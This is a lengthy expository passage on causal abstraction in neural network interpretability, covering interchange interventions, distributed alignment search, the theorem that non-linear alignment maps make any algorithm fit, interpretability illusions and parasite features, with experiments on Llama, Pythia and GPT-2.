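In 2026, Feucht and colleagues combined DAS with other experiments to study month arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. Their high-level model had three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They trained a separate rotation for each variable at many points in Llama, always at the last token of the prompt, and used at most 8 coordinates for months. In one example, the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October". Replacing the base's starting month with the source's should make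 Llama answer December, two months after October.

Swaps of the starting month and the number of months succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, a group of neurons that processes each token separately. Just after that block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while IIA for the answer reached about 100%, so the model seems to combine the two quantities there. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition showed a similar pattern.

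These scores locate the addition, but they don't show whether the model has stored 14 or February, because copying either one into another month question should make the model answer February. The evidence for 14 comes from the swaps described earlier between month questions and ordinary addition prompts. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap into an addition prompt produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

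Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons behind the result. In layer 18, they found 28 neurons whose outputs lie largely within the coordinates that DAS had found for sums. These are about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer's feed-forward block. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the block's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%.

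This is stronger evidence than a high IIA alone, because swapping between tasks and removing neurons could each have contradicted the DAS result. The evidence comes from one model and from questions that count forward through months, weekdays or hours. The researchers did not study questions that count backward or work out how the model turns 14 into February.

### What the test leaves out

An interchange test can't try every internal state of a network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues check a hand-built network for hierarchical equality. The network takes four objects as input, and there are three possible objects. This gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs, 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. A computer can run all of these, but each hidden neuron can take any real value, so the runs cover only finitely many of the infinitely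 many possible states.

Input-restricted interventions still catch many errors. For example, the hidden values 7 and 0 exposed the flawed description of the network that computes the larger of two numbers. The input (8, 1) also produces these values, so an interchange test would reveal the same disagreement. But suppose an adder stores S in h₁ and x₃ in h₃, and computes y = min(h₁, 18) + h₃. Two digits add up to at most 18, so this network passes every interchange test on digits. If we instead set both S and h₁ to 100 when x₃ is 5, the algorithm gives 105 and the network gives 23.

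Whether this matters depends on how we want to use the description. We can ignore the limit at 18 if we only want to know how the network adds digits. But if we want to control a model by editing its activations, we can't assume that the edited states resemble any that the test covered. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama's answers by editing its number features directly, they had to multiply those features by ten.

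A swap can also produce a state that no input produces, since part of the state comes from the source and the rest from the base. This doesn't happen in our example with the p and q network, because the swapped state (12, 6) is also the network's state on (4, 5, 3). In a language model, there is usually no guarantee that any input produces the swapped state. A failed swap might then mean that the description is wrong, or only that the network handles an unfamiliar state badly.

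The choice of pairs also affects the score. Researchers can test only a sample of pairs on a language model, and some pairs are much more informative than others. On a yes-or-no task, swaps that have no effect can score 50% if half of them should leave the answer unchanged, so it helps to report a separate score for the swaps that should change it. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate for pairs drawn in the same way is below about 0.3%.

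Most tests also use only the network's highest-scoring output. If a swap should leave the answer at "yes" but lowers the network's probability of "yes" from 99% to 51%, the swap still counts as a success. Comparing full distributions would reveal the change, provided the algorithm predicts probabilities and not just an answer.

A high-level step that never affects the output is even harder to test this way. Suppose we add a variable to the adding algorithm that records whether S is prime, but the algorithm never uses it. If we say that q stores this variable, every swap of q succeeds and IIA is 100%, because neither the variable nor q affects the output. But the description is false, because q is 3 both when S = 5 and x₃ = 2 and when S = 4 and x₃ = 1, so its value doesn't determine whether S is prime.

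Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, replaces activations only with activations from inputs on which the hypothesised variable has the same value, so a correct hypothesis implies that the network's performance will stay the same. For example, the hypothesis that p stores only S lets us replace p's value on (1, 2, 3) with its value on (3, 0, 7), but this changes the output from 6 to 10, which refutes the hypothesis. The method also resamples everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, and Geiger and colleagues point out that it intervenes on every connection in the network. It can feed a neuron's value from different inputs into different later neurons, so it can expose errors that ordinary swaps miss. But it accepts some wrong hypotheses that interchange interventions reject. If we claim that p and q each store the whole input, and that the output takes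 x₁ + x₂ from q and x₃ from p, causal scrubbing can replace each neuron's value only with its value from an identical input, so it can't refute the claim. An interchange intervention on q does refute it, because the output should become 12 but stays at 6. Causal scrubbing also accepts the false description of the five-copy network, since four correct copies always outvote the fifth, while a joint interchange of two copies can expose the error. Neither method detects the unused prime-number variable. Because causal scrubbing usually compares average performance, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas IIA counts each wrong output separately.

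## How much freedom the mapping may have

Every interchange test depends on an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-describes a network's activations. Researchers look for high-level variables in this new description. Distributed alignment search usually restricts φ to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Philosophers of computation worried about this kind of freedom long before anyone ran the test on a neural network.

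### Rocks that run programs

According to an early theory, a physical system runs a program if we can map its states to the program's states so that the two go through the same sequence. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we map r₁ and r₃ to A, and r₂ and r₄ to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, like the program. With other mappings, the rock would count as running any other program for four steps.

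As Geiger and colleagues recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used triviality arguments of this kind against theories that put few restrictions on the mapping. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also preserve causal structure. Each component of the program's state needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. This must also hold for states the system could have been in but wasn't. The rock fails this test because we chose its mapping after seeing the sequence, so we have no reason to expect that B would have come next if something had pushed the rock into a different state.

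Interchange interventions check exactly these counterfactuals, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that the problem remains if φ can be any invertible map.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem is that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network that solves the task. This means that we can re-describe each layer with an invertible map so that separate groups of the new coordinates carry the algorithm's variables, and the algorithm and network then agree under every input-restricted intervention. The map must leave the network's inputs unchanged, and the network's output is its highest-scoring option.

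1. The set of possible inputs is countable. This is true of text, because a finite vocabulary gives countably many strings, and of digital images. Strictly speaking, it is false of a network whose inputs can be any real numbers.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no layer loses information about the input. The paper proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, meet this condition with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. Other networks can violate it.
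3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the activations makes that output the network's clear first choice. A language model could fail this condition if its last layer had too few dimensions for its vocabulary, but the paper cites evidence that this is rare in practice.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
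5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

Large language models plausibly come close to meeting the first four conditions. The fifth is realistic for a small, well-defined task but not for an open-ended one. The second matters even in small examples. The p and q network from the previous section violates it, so no map could recover the sum of the last two digits there.

The fifth assumption also limits the theorem's reach, so that only the claim about internal steps becomes trivial. The network and the algorithm must already agree on ordinary inputs, and the map can't alter inputs or outputs, so no choice of φ can make a network appear to follow an input-output rule that it doesn't.

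### How the proof works

To illustrate the proof, suppose a network adds three digits correctly and one of its hidden layers has a different state for each of the 1,000 inputs. We re-describe this layer so that two of the new coordinates each hold a number that identifies the whole input, such as 135 for (1, 3, 5). On ordinary inputs the two coordinates are always equal.

If we swap the first coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5), the pair becomes (456, 135). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm that adds the last two numbers first predicts 12 for this swap, so we let (456, 135) stand for some unused setting of the activations that makes the network output 12. To make the algorithm that adds the first two numbers first appear to fit instead, we would choose a setting that makes the network output 14.

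Of the 1,000 × 1,000 pairs of serial numbers, 999,000 never occur on ordinary inputs. Once we assign all of them in this way, every swap succeeds. But the map now contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes only some activations that lead to each answer.

The general proof does the same for infinitely many inputs. Countably many inputs, combined with earlier swaps, lead to only countably many states in a layer, so each new coordinate can be a real number that identifies the whole state. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, and the algorithm determines the required output. By the third assumption, some activations give that output, and because the network is continuous, so do all activations close enough to them. There are uncountably many of these, so an unused one is always available and the map stays invertible. The proof proceeds layer by layer,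 and the spare neuron carries the information forward.

The proof as written fails on real hardware, which rounds each number to one of finitely many values, but the underlying problem remains. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so one coordinate can't hold a different serial number for each of the 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts in the earlier example. Eleven coordinates together can, and a layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands.

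### Experiments with more powerful maps

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. The researchers therefore tested how well gradient descent works with three kinds of map. The identity map keeps the original neurons. The linear map multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which is essentially the rotation used in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, meaning a network whose computation can run backwards. Adding layers makes it more powerful. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from swaps not used to train the map.

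The first test used the hierarchical equality task from the earlier experiments. With linear maps, the two equality relations were again easy to swap in the first layer and much harder in the third. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The earlier conclusion about where the network stores the relations therefore depended on the choice of map. Even on a network with random weights, the most powerful map reached over 80% IIA in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%.

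For one algorithm, which stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. The non-linear map reached over 99% on its own training swaps when there were only 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to fit them all. The researchers found no two inputs with identical activations, but in the third layer the closest two were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for the closest two that differed in an equality relation. The information about the first object seems to be present but hard to separate out.

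In another experiment, the researchers trained the network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The input has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair is equal and at least one of the other pairs is too. One algorithm computes whether the first and middle pairs are both equal and whether the middle and last pairs are both equal, then checks whether either result is true. The other computes whether the middle pair is equal and whether the first or last pair is equal, then checks whether both results are true. The table shows approximate IIA in the second layer, where the researchers had trained the network to store the chosen algorithm's variables.

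| Algorithm in the network | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" steps, then "or" | The same | 100% | 100% |
| Two "and" steps, then "or" | The other | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| One "or" step, then "and" | The same | 100% | 100% |
| One "or" step, then "and" | The other | 65% | 100% |

The linear map distinguished the trained algorithm from its rival in both networks, and the non-linear map did so in neither.

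### A random language model that passes

One set of experiments tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout their training. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

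The researchers tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, swapping half the coordinates of a middle layer. With a non-linear map, IIA was perfect or nearly perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, even though these models never learn the task.

The 410M model began to do the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before any training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

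The researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410M model, each trained from a different random seed, and found no good alignment for one version that had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough. In one run on a random model, the loss barely moved for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported a failure.

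These results go beyond the theorem, which requires the network to solve the task. A network that gets some inputs wrong can still score perfectly because the test swaps pair different inputs. If one of those inputs had its activations swapped into itself, nothing would change and the network would fail the swap. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA would reveal the problem here, but it wouldn't help with a network that solves the task by a different algorithm.

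### Restricting the map to linear functions

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. Under a linear map, every swap has the form

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P is one matrix that has to work for every pair of inputs. For a layer of 16 neurons, P has only 256 entries. The map in the proof could choose the result of each swap separately, and a linear map cannot.

This restriction is reasonable if the linear representation hypothesis is true, meaning that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as lines and planes. One argument for it is that a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so later layers can easily use information in this form. Researchers have found linear encodings for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and the state of a board game. But Geiger and colleagues point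 out that this work assumes that linear maps can find the relevant causal structure if it exists. These results show that linear maps often work, but not how much causal structure they miss.

There is also evidence against the general form of the hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. Each symbol therefore lay along the same line wherever it appeared in the sequence, and no linear map could separate its occurrences. Other researchers found that a non-linear probe recovered sentence syntax from a language model's activations more accurately than a linear one.

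Some apparent counterexamples to linearity are weaker. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, but a linear map can swap the whole plane that contains the circle. For example, Feucht and colleagues used rotations to swap months, which also form a circle, in Llama. Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that a representation is linear if its features can be added and scaled, however many dimensions each one takes up.

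Experts interpret this evidence differently. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for non-linear encoding as growing, and shows that linear maps, too, can produce spurious matches. The two views are partly compatible, because some of the evidence for non-linear encoding comes from small networks, and some comes from probes, which show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

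The harder problem is how to interpret a failed linear test. In the third layer of the equality network, linear maps do poorly and non-linear ones do almost perfectly. Either the network still stores the two relations in a form that linear maps can't reach, or the non-linear map is supplying them, and the scores don't show which. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named for the choice between a linear test, which can miss real structure, and an unrestricted test, which can find structure that isn't there. There is no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between. The researchers lean towards the linear hypothesis because linear scores in the Pythia results follow the model's performance, but they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may be learning part of the task.

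### Requiring the map to generalise

A map that stores 999,000 answers for an adder passes the test by memorisation, so we could require a map to work on inputs it wasn't trained on. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from a reasonable amount of data.

But the usual held-out test is too easy. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences, and the randomly initialised models still passed. When the researchers tested on completely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the randomly initialised 410M model, even with complex maps. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

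This is the best evidence that non-linear maps can be informative, since the same kind of map now separates a trained network from a random one. However, the evidence covers only one model family, one task and one algorithm. A failed search doesn't prove that no map would generalise, especially since some searches on trained models fail for no clear reason.

The results on equality tasks suggest that testing on new inputs isn't enough by itself to rule out a false description. The objects in these tasks are random vectors of four real numbers, so the test swaps almost certainly contained no object from training. Non-linear maps still scored over 80% on a random network and nearly 100% for the wrong algorithm on a trained one. The new vectors came from the same small region as the old ones, whereas new names are new tokens with their own embeddings. Researchers who require a mapping to generalise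 therefore have to specify how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Even then, a false description can pass if it gives the right predictions on every kind of input they think to test.

### Comparing with random networks

A simpler check runs the same search on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Any success there shows what the search can do without a trained mechanism. The distributed alignment search experiments included an early version of this control. In the Pythia experiment, an eight-layer map scores about 100% on both the random and the trained 410M model, so that score is not evidence about what the trained model learned.

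The comparison works less well as a correction to subtract from a score, because the fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their random versions and their corrected scores would be negative. The researchers suggest that these small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder for the map to reach. A random network scrambles its input without discarding much of it, so it can be an unusually easy target for the map.

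A random network is also the wrong comparison for many claims. Someone who claims that a network starts by adding the first pair of digits usually wants to rule out other ways of adding, and a random network doesn't add at all. The networks trained to use a known algorithm are a better baseline. In those networks, the wrong algorithm scored 65% to 75% with linear maps, so a score of 70% for a new network would be weak evidence even if a random network scored 50%.

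Researchers faced the same problem with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property that the network never computes. They tried measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, penalising probes that needed long descriptions, and reporting accuracy and complexity together. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the debate over probes was never resolved. These methods can show that one map is simpler or less prone to memorisation than another, but not how simple a map must be before we should believe it.

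### Letting explanation constrain the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that it makes causal abstraction useless. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if we can translate the system's variables into new ones without losing information, then group the new variables into a constructive abstraction. Such a claim is always relative to a class of allowed translations.

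They illustrate the difficulty with a small circuit for hierarchical equality, a task where the answer is "true" exactly when two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The circuit computes D₁, which records whether the first pair is equal, and D₂, the final answer, which it computes directly from all four objects. It never checks the second pair separately. But the second pair is equal exactly when D₁ and D₂ match. If we define a new variable that records whether they match, the algorithm that checks each pair separately becomes an exact description of the circuit.

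Under this description, to change the algorithm's value for the first pair and leave the second alone, we have to set D₁ and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that the circuit runs this algorithm. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that it does, because we can use the translation to control the circuit and correctly predict what each intervention will do. They think the intuition that something is wrong comes from our standards for a good explanation, and that a claim of implementation can be true without meeting those standards.

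A stricter standard would require the algorithm's variables to correspond to genuine representations. Harding (2023) gives three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The first condition barely restricts the map, because in the theorem's construction every coordinate carries information about everything. The second is more demanding, but Geiger and colleagues think a variable's causal role under a translation can satisfy it, even in the circuit above.

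The third condition conflicts with seeking a perfect score. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as equal. We could write an algorithm that includes this mistake and matches the network perfectly, but then there would be no error to report. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm without the mistake, even though it fits less well.

Geiger and colleagues therefore tie the choice of map to prediction. If a child can compare shapes and faces, we might claim that she checks each pair and then compares the results. We would then expect her to be able to compare arrows too, but the claim supports that prediction only if arrows feed into the same internal step. They argue that a map is more likely to support such predictions when it follows how the system works. As evidence, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps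 to find causal variables in language models and could then predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

They also suggest that the maps in the theorem are too complex to learn in practice, even with reversible networks. That fits the failed search for the first object in the equality task, but not the Pythia experiment, where gradient descent found maps for random models. So we can't rely on the difficulty of learning to exclude bad maps.

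Their proposal gives a reason to care about generalisation, which the requirement alone did not. It doesn't provide a way to tell, before testing new inputs, which maps follow the system's own workings. Linear maps may do so in many language models, but Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between artificial networks and brains, and between sets of tasks.

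## Spurious matches and rival algorithms

Restricting the alignment map to rotations rules out the lookup table that the theorem on non-linear maps relies on, but false positives can still occur. The network from the discussion of interchange interventions has hidden neurons p = S + x₃ and q = S − x₃, and it outputs p. Swapping the component along the diagonal between the two neurons transfers S perfectly from one input to another, even though q has no effect on the output.

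On the source (4, 5, 6), p is 9 higher and q is 3 higher than on the base (1, 2, 3). The swap adds half of each difference to p, a total of 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, so the output rises from 6 to 12, as the algorithm predicts. A quarter of that increase comes from q, a neuron that has no influence on the output when the network runs normally.

It is therefore debatable whether this network uses S, even though the description correctly predicts every swap. Researchers disagreed over much the same question about language models in 2023 and 2024.

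### A signal from one neuron and an effect from another

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap along some direction can succeed even though the network doesn't use that direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron is causally disconnected, meaning that changing it can't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input but would change the output if set to another value. Only the third carries x to the output.

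| Swap from input 5 into input 1 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone does not work, but swapping along their diagonal works as well as swapping h₃. The disconnected neuron supplies information about the source, and the dormant neuron turns it into a change in the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The p and q network is a milder case, because p is not dormant.

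They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task from the Pythia experiments. In this task, the model has to name the person who receives something, and the variable is again the order of the two names. Wang and colleagues (2023) had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, write the order of the names in layers 7 and 8, and heads in later layers read it and copy the right name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes very little.

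That block has 3,072 hidden activations, which its last matrix reduces to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions are therefore disconnected, which leaves plenty of room for an illusion. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for name order in this block. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

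| What the researchers swapped | Average fall in the preference for the right name | Swaps that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
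| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed. In the residual stream, all three swaps have a similar effect. In the feed-forward block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the entire block makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer.

Overfitting doesn't explain the result, since the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. The result also doesn't depend on the block's trained weights. When the researchers replaced those weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and it had an even stronger effect.

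The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, DAS found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also studied ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by making a small change to the weights of one feed-forward block. Hase and colleagues (2023) had noticed that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that intervening along a single direction closely reproduces a ROME edit in many middle layers, and that this intervention also depends on a disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

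### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". Earlier layers determine how activations vary with the input, and nothing prevents some of that variation from lying in directions that later layers ignore. A direction that faithfully tracks a variable will therefore usually have a disconnected part, so finding one is no reason to dismiss the direction.

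They support this by applying the test of removing the disconnected part to h₃, the neuron in the copying network that everyone agrees carries the input to the output. A rise of 2 in h₃ cancels a fall of 1 in h₂, so making both changes together leaves the output the same. Removing this disconnected part from the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from input 5 into input 1 along the remaining direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the correct neuron.

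However, the 1.8 depends on a choice of scale. The remaining direction is shorter than the original, which shrinks the change. If we restore it to full length, the swap gives 5. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but for this swap it removes it. The rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues either, because the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ then passes as well. The example is too small to show whether the test works, because the network has only one output number and copying the one direction that affects it always copies the whole output.

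Wu and colleagues also argue that the network copies its input in two ways at once, as x − x + x does, and that both descriptions are correct. Makelov and colleagues largely concede this for the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal take the role of h₃. In GPT-2, such a re-description would have to mix feed-forward activations with those of the residual stream. They also accept that a feed-forward block might contain two pathways for name order that normally cancel. But their results suggest that such a pair would have to exist in nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating parts of a model, which they find implausible.

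In their reply, Wu and colleagues also point out that only 4.2% of swaps in GPT-2's feed-forward block changed the answer, while the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They read this as a failure to find anything, and contrast it with scores of about 85% in their own work on the language model Alpaca. This is a fair point about interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), since a score of 4.2% is far too low to support a description. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the shift in preference is the better measure, because several components usually contribute to an answer and three shifts of this size would reverse the answer.

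The two sides partly defend different claims. The experiment supports, at least in part, the claim that a researcher can control GPT-2's preference by changing this direction, but the −8% is strong evidence against the claim that the block normally passes on the order of the names. The positions are also closer than the titles suggest, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, published under the same title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

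### Parasite features

An illusion of this kind needs a disconnected direction and a dormant one. *Parasite Features* describes a more general problem, in which the model can use both directions, so checking for disconnected and dormant ones isn't enough. Sutter and colleagues start with a thought experiment. They take a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number and add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping along the combined direction then makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number.

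A parasite feature combines two causally unrelated directions: a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, and a steering direction, which changes the output. A theorem shows that, under three assumptions, an invertible linear map can combine them so that every interchange intervention succeeds.

1. A steering direction exists. Pushing a state far enough one way along it produces one behaviour, and pushing it far enough the other way produces the opposite.
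2. A discriminative direction exists. It separates the inputs with the property from those without it, leaving a gap between them.
3. The directions are not parallel, and the inputs are separated well enough. Within each class, the states must lie close together along the discriminative direction compared with their distance from the steering thresholds.

To see why the third assumption matters, suppose that all states lie below −1 or above +1 along the discriminative direction, and that states in the same class differ by at most 0.1. Along the steering direction, they lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the output changes only below −2 or above +2. A linear map can multiply a difference along the first direction by 2 and add the result along the second. A swap between classes then moves the state by at least 4, which is enough to cross the threshold from any starting point. A swap within a class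 moves it by at most 0.2, which is too little to change the output. Any multiplier from 1.25 to 15 would work.

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference. When the directions are at right angles, the rotation can pass on at most half the difference, as it did with q in the p and q network. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the classes to be much further apart.

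Both theorems also hold only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, a condition missing from their stated assumptions. Otherwise, swapping an input into itself would reveal the mismatch. In the thought experiment, anyone who ran the model on "The woman next to the counter" would see that it continues with "is" and could reject the gender rule without any swaps. A parasite is harder to notice when the proposed algorithm gives the right outputs.

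### Subject gender and the carried one

Sutter and colleagues tested one case of each kind, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates all the activations of a layer and then stretches the plane formed by the first two coordinates. The swap replaces the first coordinate.

In the first case, they trained the map to make Pythia-1B follow the gender rule, with singular verbs for masculine subjects and plural verbs for feminine ones. They trained it on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50, and the swaps had strong effects in many layers. Plain rotations had weaker effects in Pythia, but not in every model. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation and the best of the more flexible maps both made the target verb form about 12 times as likely relative to the other form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation made it about 8 times as likely, and the best flexible map about 17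 times.

The second case is a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the carry-one variable in two-digit addition, which records whether the last digits add up to 10 or more. It is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11, so replacing the first sum's value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark included this variable for Llama-3.1-8B, and rotations had failed to find it. The more flexible map found it, most clearly in layer 20.

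This result could mean that the model represents the carry in a form that rotations miss. To check, Sutter and colleagues first trained maps to make the carry add or subtract a number other than 10. Every number from 1 to 9 worked, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition adds 3 to the answer when there is a carry, so successfully training a map to make the carry add 10 isn't evidence that the model has a carry-one variable in this plane.

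They also removed the two coordinates from the model's activations in layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop may be real, but it is tiny. Since 45% of random pairs of last digits produce a carry, a model that needed this plane to carry should have made many more mistakes. When Feucht and colleagues disabled their 28 neurons in the same model, it got most additions wrong. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that removal can miss a part the model uses, because language models can sometimes compensate for the loss.

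As a last check, the researchers moved the states of randomly chosen prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed. In both parasitic cases, the ordinary prompts lay in a region where the output did not change. The two classes of prompt were separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the output. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on a variable that the model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural. The prompts then lay inside the regions that produced their own verb forms, and the same direction could both separate the classes and change the output.

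This comparison is useful, but it covers only one faithful variable, and right angles suggest a parasite but don't define one. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite by the causal independence of its two directions. They say they have no full definition of independence, but give two sufficient conditions. Either the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output. They also caution that finding a parasite doesn't prove that the proposed variable is absent. Llama might still represent the carry somewhere else, or in a non-linear form.

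Testing on new words doesn't remove the problem. In another experiment, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and the researchers trained a map to make the topic control that judgement. On nouns and adjectives absent from the training set, swapping between food and entertainment multiplied the odds of the target judgement over the other one by about 37.

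### Swaps that lead to unusual states

Both problems arise when a swap makes the network do something it doesn't normally do, so another approach is to check whether the swapped state is unusual. Grant and colleagues (2025) use the term "divergent representations" for directions that are normally inactive but become active under intervention. In Sutter and colleagues' summary, divergence is harmless if it only affects directions that the network ignores, but pernicious if it activates pathways through states that the network doesn't normally reach.

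The dormant neuron in the copying network fits the second description, because it is 0 on every real input and 2 after the swap. Sutter and colleagues regard parasite features as a special case of pernicious divergence that may be harder to detect. For example, a model often enters states that produce plural verbs when it processes plural subjects. A swap could put the model in one of these familiar states when the input is "The woman", even though that input would never lead there on its own.

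In the p and q network, an ordinary input also produces the swapped state, so a check for unusual states would find nothing wrong. The check would not settle whether the network uses S.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

A parasite is a false match, but a network might also have several matches, none of them obviously false. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

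They first listed the network's circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections, and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps. They tested two of the 56 suitable formulas for XOR by hand. Both had perfect IIA, and together they had 159 different perfect mappings onto the network, not counting those that merely restricted another mapping.

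Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates.

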